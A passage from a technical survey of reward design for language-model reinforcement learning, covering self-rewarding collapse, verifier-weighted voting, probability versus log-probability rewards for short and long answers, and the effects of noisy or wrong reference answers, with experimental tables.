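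The outcome depends on whether the problems become confident before the shared shift takes over. Each problem's own term is divided by N, so with more problems, each one takes more updates to become confident. The strength of the shared term does not depend on N. A large data set therefore gives the shift more time to grow, and eventually every problem gets the same answer. Ding estimates the number of problems at which this happens as

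N_c ≈ log(1/δ) / ( λ² · log[ F_max / F(a) ] )

where δ is the size of the random shift, a is the initial confidence in log-odds, and F_max is the largest value of F, about 0.096. Collapse requires more problems if the shared effect is weak or the model starts out confident. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 0.62 for each problem's favored answer, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward approached 1. This number happens to be close to the threshold found by He, Zuo and colleagues, but the match means little because λ was an arbitrary choice.

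Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to decide which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. An ordinary version often collapsed, and more training problems made collapse more frequent. A version in which no parameter could push every answer the same way never collapsed, but adding such a parameter back made it collapse. This is good evidence that shared parameters can cause collapse.

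The theory is worse at predicting when a particular network will collapse. Predictions based on measurements taken before training were right in 71% of cases, which was no better than always predicting collapse. One network that the theory predicted would be safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and the theory covers majority voting but does not address the short or repetitive responses that other rewards produced.

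A bonus for giving a balanced mix of answers stopped the Transformer from answering every problem the same way, but accuracy still fell to chance because the model settled on a different pattern unrelated to the task. Preventing one visible form of collapse therefore does not guarantee that a model keeps solving the task.

### Occasional outside checks

Some researchers try to stabilize training without outside information. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether average self-certainty can support lasting improvement. Instead, it compares several levels of certainty across the responses in a group and converts the comparisons into 0/1 rewards. Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilizers of this kind delay collapse but cannot correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

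A limited amount of outside checking can stop a popular wrong answer from winning the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such an answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round, and uses a tool to check responses before the vote. For example, a wrong answer might have five votes and the right one three. If the tool confirms one of the three correct responses and a confirmed response counts as four votes, the right answer wins by six to five.

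The tool doesn't have to be very accurate. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the responses it confirmed were right, but weighting the votes this way beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every unconfirmed response made the results worse. A weighted vote can still reach the right answer when the tool makes a mistake, because the other responses also count.

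Gupta and Joshi describe two other kinds of check. JURY-RL translates the majority answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and looks for a proof before rewarding it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with true answers. The translation can introduce errors, but 84.5% of the answers that passed were right. Another study obtained true answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

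In some tasks, the policy can check its own work because checking is much easier than solving. He, Zuo and colleagues tested this on Countdown, the number puzzle on which RARO did well. The policy wrote a solution and then, given a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. Using this judgment as the reward worked much better than using an entropy reward. The rewards became less accurate around step 200 but then recovered, while the number of correct solutions kept rising.

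The model's ability to follow instructions was important. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from just above 60% to over 80%. It worked with both checking prompts the researchers tried, while the base model worked with only one. Countdown is a favorable test, as it was for RARO, because its solutions are easy to check.

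## Whether one likelihood reward serves short answers, long answers and ordinary text

Suppose one reasoning trace gives the reference answer a probability of one in a million, and another gives it one in ten thousand. The second trace makes the answer a hundred times more probable, but the two probabilities differ by only 0.000099. Their logarithms, −13.8 and −9.2, differ by 4.6. A policy therefore learns a great deal from this pair of traces when rewarded with the log-probability and almost nothing when rewarded with the probability. The choice matters much less for likely answers, since 0.5 and 0.9 differ by 0.4 as probabilities and by 0.59 as logarithms.

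Long answers always have very low probabilities. One model that Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained had a perplexity of 3.62 on stored mathematical proofs, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.28. At that rate, a 100-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶. If a better trace raised the log-probability of every token by 0.1, the proof would become 22,000 times more likely but its probability would still be only about 10⁻⁵², while the log-probability reward would rise by 10. Yang, Fu and colleagues therefore call log-probabilities more practical for long reference answers. A developer who wants one reward for everything also needs to know the drawbacks of using the logarithm on short answers.

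### What the logarithm changes

A policy that always gave the reference answer would earn the maximum from either reward, as Tang and colleagues point out. The two rewards differ in how they train a policy that falls short. VeriFree weights both terms of its update by q, the probability of the reference answer after the trace. With a log-probability reward, the update (before subtracting a baseline) is

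log q · ∇ log π(z | p) + 1 · ∇ log π(a* | p, z)

Zhou and colleagues use their example of the 7 apples to object to the fixed weight of 1, which trains the policy to write the reference answer even after flawed reasoning. VeriFree's weight of q avoids this but makes long answers nearly impossible to learn. If a proof has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁶, its term in the update is almost zero, however good the trace was.

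Experience with JEPO supports both sides. Its answer term needed a very small weight on short answers but full weight on proofs. Tang and colleagues suspect that a larger weight on short answers teaches the policy to memorize the reference answer regardless of the trace. For a proof, the trace is usually only an outline, so the policy still has to learn to write the proof itself.

The logarithm also changes which questions count most. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates the two objectives through a series. If s is the policy's probability of success on a question, then

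log s = −[ (1 − s) + (1 − s)²/2 + (1 − s)³/3 + … ]

Each power (1 − s)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the success rate s, which is equivalent to keeping only the first term of the series for log s. This approximation is fair for a question that the policy solves half the time (−0.5 instead of −0.69), but poor at a success rate of 1% (−0.99 instead of −4.61). With the logarithm, a small improvement at 1% counts 50 times as much as an equal improvement at 50%. The paper proposes a family of objectives between s and log s that get closer to log s as the available computation increases.

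Developers have continued to use the simple version. *GeneralThinker* (2026) replaces the policy's boxed answer with the reference answer and uses the reference answer's log-probability as the reward, because a verifier's 0/1 score provides little information about each response.

### Short answers

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues published the most direct comparison of these rewards. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, on four data sets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, have short answers that a program can check. NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca, which contains general instructions with written responses, each have about 50,000 answers, most of them long.

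The researchers compared seven methods: supervised fine-tuning without traces, a 0/1 reward, the probability (as in VeriFree), the mean token probability (as in RLPR), the log-probability, the log-probability divided by the answer's length, and JEPO, which averages the probabilities of several traces before taking the logarithm. The table shows the results on short answers with 32 responses per question.

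| Model and data | Measure | Before training | 0/1 reward | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Greedy | 17.1% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| | Sampled | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 38.4% | 34.7% |
| | Perplexity | 67.3 | 13.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | Greedy | 21.2% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| | Sampled | 16.6% | 55.4% | 53.3% | 47.3% | 44.2% |
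| | Perplexity | 8.9 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Greedy | 10.1% | 28.6% | 31.8% | 30.8% | 32.4% |
| | Sampled | 5.2% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 21.7% | 18.0% |
| | Perplexity | 137.3 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Greedy | 14.0% | 38.3% | 38.7% | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| | Sampled | 11.0% | 38.6% | 36.8% | 28.8% | 25.8% |
| | Perplexity | 13.1 | 34.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length changed accuracy by less than 2 points in every case. Supervised fine-tuning lowered greedy accuracy on both data sets, so the reasoning traces were essential here.

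With greedy decoding, the choice of reward made little difference. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood reward beat the 0/1 reward at this group size, but for Qwen on DeepScaleR the log-probability reward scored slightly lower than the 0/1 reward. Each figure averages only two runs, and the reported spread for the 0/1 reward in that comparison is 2.4 points, so most of these differences are too small to rank the methods.

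The rewards do differ on the other two measures. With sampled decoding, the log-probability reward did 7 to 13 points worse than the 0/1 reward, but it reduced perplexity to about 2, lower than supervised fine-tuning did.

An example shows how the same reward can produce all three results. Suppose that after traces of a certain kind, the reference answer is A for 60% of questions and B for the other 40%, and the policy can't tell these questions apart. Let x be the probability it gives to A, with the rest going to B. The expected probability reward is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1. The expected log-probability reward is 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.6.

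| Best policy for | Probability of A | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability reward | 1 | 60% | 60% | Infinite |
| Log-probability reward | 0.6 | 60% | 52% | 1.96 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe the real models similarly. Training with the log-probability leads a policy to give some probability to every plausible answer, so it is less often confidently wrong. The loss in sampled accuracy matters to a developer who samples several answers and takes a vote, but not to one who decodes greedily. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also believe that testing with sampled answers explains why log-probability rewards looked weak on MATH in earlier work by Tang and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues had cited that work against log-probability rewards.

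The probability reward's perplexity is poor partly because it is measured after a single trace. Averaging the answer's probability over 32 traces lowered Llama's perplexity on MATH from 7.1 to 3.7 with the probability reward, and from 2.2 to 2.0 with the log-probability reward.

For Qwen on DeepScaleR, 0/1 rewards raised perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9 while greedy accuracy more than doubled. Similarly, when Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with algebra software as the checker, accuracy improved but the reference answers did not become more probable. Such a checker accepts many forms of an answer, so the reward does not favor the reference form.

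#### Smaller groups

Kwiatkowski and colleagues repeated the experiments with four responses per question and included JEPO, which is harder to implement efficiently for large groups.

| Model and data | Decoding | 0/1 reward | Probability | Log-probability | JEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Greedy | 42.1% | 40.5% | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| | Sampled | 40.3% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, MATH | Greedy | 53.2% | 54.6% | 51.7% | 54.0% |
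| | Sampled | 50.3% | 48.8% | 36.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Greedy | 26.2% | 27.0% | 28.9% | 28.2% |
| | Sampled | 21.1% | 23.5% | 15.6% | 19.2% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Greedy | 37.9% | 37.6% | 36.2% | 37.0% |
| | Sampled | 31.6% | 31.3% | 22.3% | 27.1% |

In these runs, the log-probability reward did about 1.5 points worse than the 0/1 reward in three of the four greedy comparisons, so it may need large groups to match 0/1 rewards. The researchers found no strong difference between JEPO and the log-probability reward with greedy decoding and concluded that JEPO's extra complexity was not justified. But with sampled decoding, JEPO scored 3.5 to 6.2 points higher in all four cases, which fits its greater tolerance of failed traces.

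#### Low starting scores

The untrained Qwen model's greedy score of 21.2% on MATH is surprisingly low. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, measured 63.2% for the same model, higher than any of the trained versions reached. Kwiatkowski and colleagues counted only exact string matches inside particular tags and limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so much of the improvement during training probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form.

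All seven methods were scored on the same test, so this doesn't invalidate the comparisons between them. But the 0/1 reward in training also required an exact match, while many checkers that developers use accept equivalent answers. The experiments therefore show that likelihood rewards can match a strict checker, but one that accepts equivalent answers might have done better than both.

### Long answers

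No program can grade the long answers, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only how well each trained model predicted held-out reference answers. The table shows this as perplexity, followed by the average trace length in tokens. The lengths include formatting, which makes up the entire 5-token trace after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model and data | Before training | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability | JEPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
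|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 (474) | 3.62 (470) | 3.05 (9) | 3.04 (9) | 3.04 (34) | 3.04 (5) |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 (226) | 3.27 (225) | 2.78 (10) | 2.77 (5) | 2.78 (14) | 2.77 (5) |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 (134) | 4.84 (59) | 2.59 (9) | 2.56 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.56 (5) |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 (84) | 3.66 (17) | 2.46 (15) | 2.44 (17) | 2.45 (17) | 2.44 (5) |

The models learned nothing about proofs from the plain probability reward, as expected from the arithmetic. The log-probability reward matched supervised fine-tuning, but only after the policy had almost stopped reasoning. On NuminaProof, Llama's traces shrank from 474 tokens to 9, of which only about 4 could contain reasoning. Training was then in effect supervised fine-tuning, but it used more compute because the trainer still had to sample responses.

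Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that the log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. However, the mean token probability comes very close, closer than the plain probability does. It trailed the log-probability by at most 0.03 in perplexity on long answers and beat it in sampled accuracy on short ones.

#### Why the traces disappeared

On short answers, the traces also shrank at first under log-probability rewards, but they recovered as training went on. To find the cause of the initial drop, the researchers generated 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems with the untrained Llama model. Within a given problem, shorter traces tended to make the reference answer more probable. When the researchers pooled all the proof problems, the correlation between length and probability became slightly positive. A group baseline only compares traces for the same problem, so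 only the correlation within each problem affects training. With the plain probability, the researchers found no correlation within problems, because tiny probabilities are almost indistinguishable.

They tried three ways to preserve the traces:

- **A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model.** The traces stayed longer, but the reference answers became less probable than without the penalty.
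- **A penalty for short traces.** Every token below a threshold of 100 to 500 cost the policy a fixed amount, chosen to cancel what it had gained by shortening its traces early in training. This had the same drawback.
- **A warm start.** The untrained model generated traces, and supervised fine-tuning then taught it to predict the reference answers after them, without training the traces themselves. In the reinforcement learning that followed, traces on NuminaProof settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

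The warm start suggests that the model was initially unused to writing a reference answer after a trace, since the answer had been more probable directly after the question than after a trace. It doesn't explain why the surviving traces didn't help. Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that long traces may take longer to learn because it is harder to tell which of their tokens helped. But then the penalty for short traces should have worked, and the plain probability should have caused the same temporary drop on short answers. The second is that a model may reason internally while it writes a long answer, whereas a short answer leaves no room for this.

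The scoring method may also contribute. When the trainer scores the hundredth token of a proof, the model already has the first 99 tokens of the reference in its context. Those tokens reveal the approach, so a trace that contains the approach can add little to the score.

#### Would dividing by the standard deviation help?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues used RLOO, which does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. This could have contributed to the failure of plain probability as a reward. For two traces with probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, RLOO gives advantages of about ±0.0001, while GRPO gives ±1, the same as for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. A model might therefore have learned something with GRPO that it could not learn with RLOO.

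It would not have solved the whole problem, because the term that trains the reference answer still has the weight q, which is close to zero. Standard 32-bit arithmetic also cannot represent a number as small as 10⁻⁵⁶, so software that didn't work with logarithms would round every reward in the group to zero. The experiments rule out using VeriFree's published reward for long answers, but they don't rule out every method based on the plain probability.

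#### Judging what the model writes

Low perplexity does not guarantee good writing. Jiang and colleagues note that VeriFree and RLPR had been tested only on answers of about ten words, so they used RLPR to train Qwen2.5 base models on 10,000 open-ended prompts and averaged the scores from five benchmarks of conversation and instruction following.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
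| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 answers | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 answers | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubrics marked by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLPR did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, so a likelihood reward can train a model to write useful long answers. But it did no better than rubrics, the other main method for such answers, and worse than supervised fine-tuning on ten times as much data.

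Jiang and colleagues' method, RLVRR, also uses reference answers but not their probability. GPT-4o-mini first lists the key points of a reference answer and picks short keywords for each, which make up about 15% of the reference text. During training, a program looks for these keywords in the policy's response and finds the longest sequence of them that appears in the same order in both texts. If the reference has "fever, rest, fluids, doctor" and the response has "rest, fever, fluids, doctor", the longest shared sequence has three of the four keywords, for a score of 0.75. This score makes up half of the reward, and the other half comes from small programs that check style, such as length and formatting.

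This method allows more varied wording than a likelihood reward does and needs no second model during training. Jiang and colleagues developed it themselves. It uses up to three references per prompt, so its lead over RLPR may be partly due to the additional data.

### Longer training on proofs

Tang and colleagues got a more encouraging result with JEPO. Using the full answer term, they trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on a set of 58,088 proofs, holding some out for testing. At both sizes, JEPO made the test proofs more probable than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data, and it was still ahead at the end of training.

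Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of training. Tang and colleagues trained about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Their models were also larger, which may matter just as much. A 3-billion-parameter model may write such poor proof outlines that it does better without them.

JEPO's advantage is less impressive if we count computation instead of passes through the data. The policy has to generate four traces for every proof, while supervised fine-tuning only reads the text. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' warm-start experiment, reinforcement learning did no better than supervised fine-tuning when both had equal computation. Even the best models of the time were poor judges of proofs, so Tang and colleagues measured only the probability of the stored proofs, and nobody checked whether the proofs JEPO's policy wrote were valid.

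Tang and colleagues found that JEPO worked poorly on proofs if they divided the log-probability by the number of tokens, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to a log-probability reward. This is probably because JEPO averages the probabilities from several traces before taking the logarithm, so the division changes how much each trace contributes. When each trace's log-probability is used separately, the division only rescales the rewards for each question. For example, if one trace makes a 100-token proof e¹⁰ times more probable than another does, it dominates JEPO's average. After the division, the ratio between them is only e^0.1, or about 1.1, and the two traces count almost equally.

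#### Mixed data

Most real collections contain some answers that a program can check and some that it can't. Tang and colleagues tested this case with about 22,000 problems. They estimated that at least 40% had answers that algebra software could not check, such as a statement about all real numbers x. They compared JEPO and ordinary reinforcement learning with a combination of the two, which uses the checker's scores if at least one response in the group is right and JEPO otherwise.

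When the same algebra software marked the test, ordinary reinforcement learning improved slightly faster than JEPO. When a language model reconsidered the answers that the software had rejected, JEPO and the combination improved faster than ordinary reinforcement learning and finished slightly higher, especially on the uncheckable problems. The combination did well on both measures and also uses groups that would otherwise provide no training signal, so it seems a better choice for mixed data than applying one reward to everything.

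### When the trace gets long

Likelihood rewards can also work poorly for short answers when the trace before the answer is long. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration* (October 2026), Kao, Zhao and colleagues reported that these rewards separate good traces from bad ones less well as the traces get longer. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 128 questions from each of two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The model answered each question eight times, in up to 1,536 tokens. After short traces, the reference answer was clearly more probable when the trace had led to a right answer, but after long traces its probability was similar either way. The variance of the rewards within a group also fell with length, so individual rewards differed less from the group baseline.

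The researchers call this posterior concentration and offer a mathematical explanation. The log-probability of the reference answer after a trace is the difference between two log-probabilities:

log π(a* | p, z) = log π(z, a* | p) − log π(z | p)

Earlier research found that long texts of the same length from one model have similar log-probabilities per token. These are close to the negative of the average entropy, which depends on the length of the text and not on its content. If Hₙ is the expected total entropy of the first n tokens, and the answer has m tokens, then after a trace of n tokens

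log π(a* | p, z) ≈ −(Hₙ₊ₘ − Hₙ)

The right-hand side does not depend on what the trace contains, so if the approximation were exact, every trace of length n would earn the same reward.

The proof also assumes that the errors in this approximation become nearly equal for different traces as the traces get longer. For two traces of the same length, the difference between these errors is the entire difference in log reward, so assuming this difference is small comes close to assuming the conclusion. The earlier research supports only a weaker claim about errors per token. If one trace makes the answer about 150 times more probable than another does, the difference in log-probability is 5, which is only 0.005 per token over 1,000 tokens. The earlier result also concerns text that the model generates, whereas here the trainer inserts the reference answer. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that they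 have not shown when the assumption holds.

The measurements are therefore the stronger evidence, but they too have an alternative explanation. Models tend to write more on hard questions, so the long traces may come from questions on which the model is unsure however much it writes. The researchers also measured probabilities rather than log-probabilities, so the experiment does not show whether a reward based on log-probabilities would have the same problem.

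#### Fewer uncertain questions and shorter traces

Kao and colleagues' method, RLCPR, makes two changes to RLPR, one of which is to skip many of the questions likely to produce groups of responses with similar rewards. The trainer adds "In short, the answer is" to each question, lets the model write three tokens, and measures their average entropy. It then randomly drops 70% of the questions in the top three-tenths by entropy, 20% of those in the bottom three-tenths, and 45% of the rest. RLPR also discards groups with similar rewards, but only after generating them, which uses more computation.

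Second, RLCPR penalizes length in groups that show signs of concentration. A group qualifies if even its shortest trace is longer than 80% of the traces in the batch and the gap between its highest and lowest rewards is among the smallest 20%. The penalty for a trace z is

penalty = −0.5 · (|z| − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

In a group with traces of 900, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, the penalties are 0, −0.25 and −0.5. The penalties start at step 160.

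Kao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 77,000 prompts from outside mathematics.

| Benchmark | RLPR | RLCPR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 58.5% | 61.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.4% | 40.7% |
| TheoremQA | 57.1% | 61.1% |
| WebInstruct | 78.0% | 78.9% |
| MATH-500 | 80.7% | 82.9% |
| Minerva | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| Average | 56.2% | 58.0% |

After 320 steps, RLCPR's policy had generated 0.75 billion tokens, compared with 1.99 billion for RLPR, and was more accurate on MMLU-Pro. RLCPR's worse result on GPQA-Diamond may result from favoring easy questions and short traces, since that benchmark's questions are hard and may require long reasoning.

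Both parts were necessary. On Minerva, the baseline scored 57.8%, the length penalty alone 59.7%, skipping questions alone 56.6%, and the two together 64.5%. The method is also sensitive to its settings. It did worse than RLPR on MMLU-Pro, TheoremQA and WebInstruct when the penalty weight was 0.2 instead of 0.5, or when the penalty applied from the start. Because the tests measure accuracy, they don't show directly that the rewards became better at separating good traces from bad ones. Shorter traces and a better choice of questions could have helped for other reasons.

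### Rewards from ordinary text

Any text can supply reference answers if the task is to predict what comes next. A trainer can cut off a web page, have the policy reason about how the page continues, and use the actual continuation as the reference. Nobody has to label anything, but He, Zuo and colleagues distinguish this from self-generated rewards because the standard comes from the text rather than from the policy.

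*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes the version closest to a rule-based checker. The policy reasons, predicts the next token, and earns a reward if its prediction matches the text. The paper reports that a model trained this way is a better starting point for later reinforcement learning and ends up performing better. It also argues that such a simple rule leaves little opportunity for reward hacking.

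Like any exact-match reward, the rule gives no credit for reasonable alternatives. If the text is "The cat slept on the bed", a policy that predicts "sofa" instead of "bed" gets no reward. Generating a trace before a token also takes far more compute than ordinary pretraining, which scores every token of a text in a single pass.

*RLP* (2025) describes a method that gives partial credit. It rewards a trace for its information gain, meaning how much it improves the prediction of the actual next token x:

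reward = log π(x | earlier text, z) − log π(x | earlier text)

If the trace raises the probability of "bed" from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the trace lowers it to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The policy can therefore learn from a token it would not have guessed. As in RLPR, a group baseline would cancel the log-probability without the trace, but subtracting that term makes the reward positive only when reasoning helped. This is informative in ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning.

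According to *RLP*, the method works with web pages, academic papers and the data used for supervised fine-tuning. The paper argues that a direct comparison with methods for training a finished model, such as rewards based on confidence, would not be meaningful, so it is hard to say how good its reward is compared with the others. He, Zuo and colleagues describe RLPT, an extension of the same idea in which the policy predicts whole segments of text instead of single tokens. Longer segments bring back the problem of tiny probabilities, so the choice between a probability and its logarithm matters again.

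Gurung and Lapata (2025) apply a likelihood reward to a much longer continuation. Their method, VR-CLI ("verifiable reward with completion likelihood improvement"), trains a model to reason about stories using unlabeled books. A reasoning trace earns more reward if it makes the book's actual continuation more probable. According to Tang and colleagues, this reward corresponds to the first term of the log-probability update, and VR-CLI has no second term to train the model on the continuation itself. The objection about the 7 apples therefore doesn't apply, because the policy is never trained to write the reference text after a bad trace.

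Leaving out the answer term hurts performance if the policy must also write the final text. Tang and colleagues tested a version of JEPO on proofs without this term, which makes it similar to VR-CLI. The probability of the test proofs rose at first but levelled off lower than with the full method. Stories may be different, because a plan for the next chapter can be useful even if the model hasn't learned the author's wording, and a writer might want the plan but not a model that imitates the author.

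## How much an inaccurate reward harms training

Every reward described so far is sometimes wrong, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions, and according to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered accuracy by only about 4 points. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* draws a similar conclusion about rubric judges. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue the opposite. Most of these results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error.

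### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a checker makes its mistakes at random, whatever the response looks like. It rewards a wrong answer with probability FP and rejects a right answer with probability FN. Right answers then earn 1 − FN on average and wrong answers earn FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FP − FN

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (FP = 0.1) and rejects 30% of right ones (FN = 0.3), the average reward is 0.7 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones. J is the difference between them, 0.6. A perfect checker has J = 1.

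The group baseline turns this difference into a simple rule. If the policy solves a problem with probability s, the average reward is FP + J · s. Subtracting it gives these average advantages:

right answer: (1 − FN) − (FP + J · s) = J · (1 − s)

wrong answer: FP − (FP + J · s) = −J · s

With a perfect checker, the advantages would be 1 − s for a correct answer and −s for an incorrect one. Random errors therefore multiply the average training signal by J. For a problem that the policy solves half the time (s = 0.5), error rates of 0.1 and 0.3 give J = 0.6, which shrinks the average advantages from ±0.5 to ±0.3, but they keep the correct sign.

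Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rate or Fate?* that random errors slow training without changing its final outcome, as long as J is above zero. If J = 0, as when the reward is a coin toss, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward and the policy drifts. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average, and training makes them more common until they dominate.

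Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and adding random errors to the test results. Each figure averages five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
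| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as predicted. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so the results don't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one. The theory also assumes no penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J lowers the accuracy at that point, so more training would not close the gap.

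#### False positives or false negatives

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can explain the difference, but it also suggests that the conclusion depends on how often the policy succeeds. For a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is about 1.55 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. Most answers to such a problem are wrong, so false positives add much more variation to the rewards than false negatives do, and GRPO divides by a larger number. For a problem that the policy solves 87% of the time, the gap is about 0.68 with false negatives alone and 1.55 with false positives alone.

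False negatives should therefore do more harm late in training on an easy task. One result described below fits this. A model trained on arithmetic solved 93.5% of the problems when trained with a perfect checker, 87.4% with 50% false positives, and 80.0% with 50% false negatives. A second model showed a small difference in the other direction.

#### Experiments with reversed rewards

Lv and colleagues reversed the reward for every response to randomly chosen questions, giving wrong answers 1 and right answers 0. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. J is 0.2 when 40% are reversed, so the policy did well with a very weak signal, but it learned nothing at 50%, where J is zero.

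The low starting score exaggerates how much the model learned from the noisy reward. In experiments by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, the same model averaged 41% on six mathematical benchmarks before training, so much of the rise from 4.8% probably came from changes in answer format. How much noise a model tolerates also varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the reward was reversed on only 30% of the questions, although J was 0.4.

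How the errors are distributed also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, an April 2026 study of programming rewards described by Gupta and Joshi, reversing every score in up to 15% of the groups kept the best validation result within 2 points of the clean run. Reversing 10% of the individual scores lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Groups in which every answer is wrong are a likely reason. If all the scores in such a group are reversed together, they remain identical and cause no update. If each score independently has a 10% chance of being reversed, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one false reward. When there is exactly one, GRPO gives that response an advantage of about 2.6. These mistaken updates cancel out on average, but they add a lot of noise to training, which J does not measure.

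In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Training in that study ran for a fixed number of passes, with a penalty for moving away from the original model but no limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points.

#### Correcting for known error rates

If the trainer knows FP and FN, it can undo the errors on average:

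corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / J

In the example above, an observed 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and an observed 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.6, or about −0.17. Right answers then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.

The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so the trainer has to apply it after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it completely. With RLOO, it amounts to a higher learning rate. It also amplifies the noise, and at J = 0.1 the two possible corrected rewards are 10 apart.

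A second method, called forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate. The trainer can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected rule-based reward.

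### Wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang object that random reversals poorly imitate the errors that occur in practice. A rule-based checker with a wrong reference answer makes the same mistake every time. If the stored answer to a problem is 25 and the right answer is 70, every response ending in 25 earns a reward, so the mistakes never cancel out.

Zhu and Kang began with data from earlier researchers, who had used supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B as reference answers and found little harm. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers by hand and found that 8 were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had not recognized an equivalent form. They then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem and removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong references.

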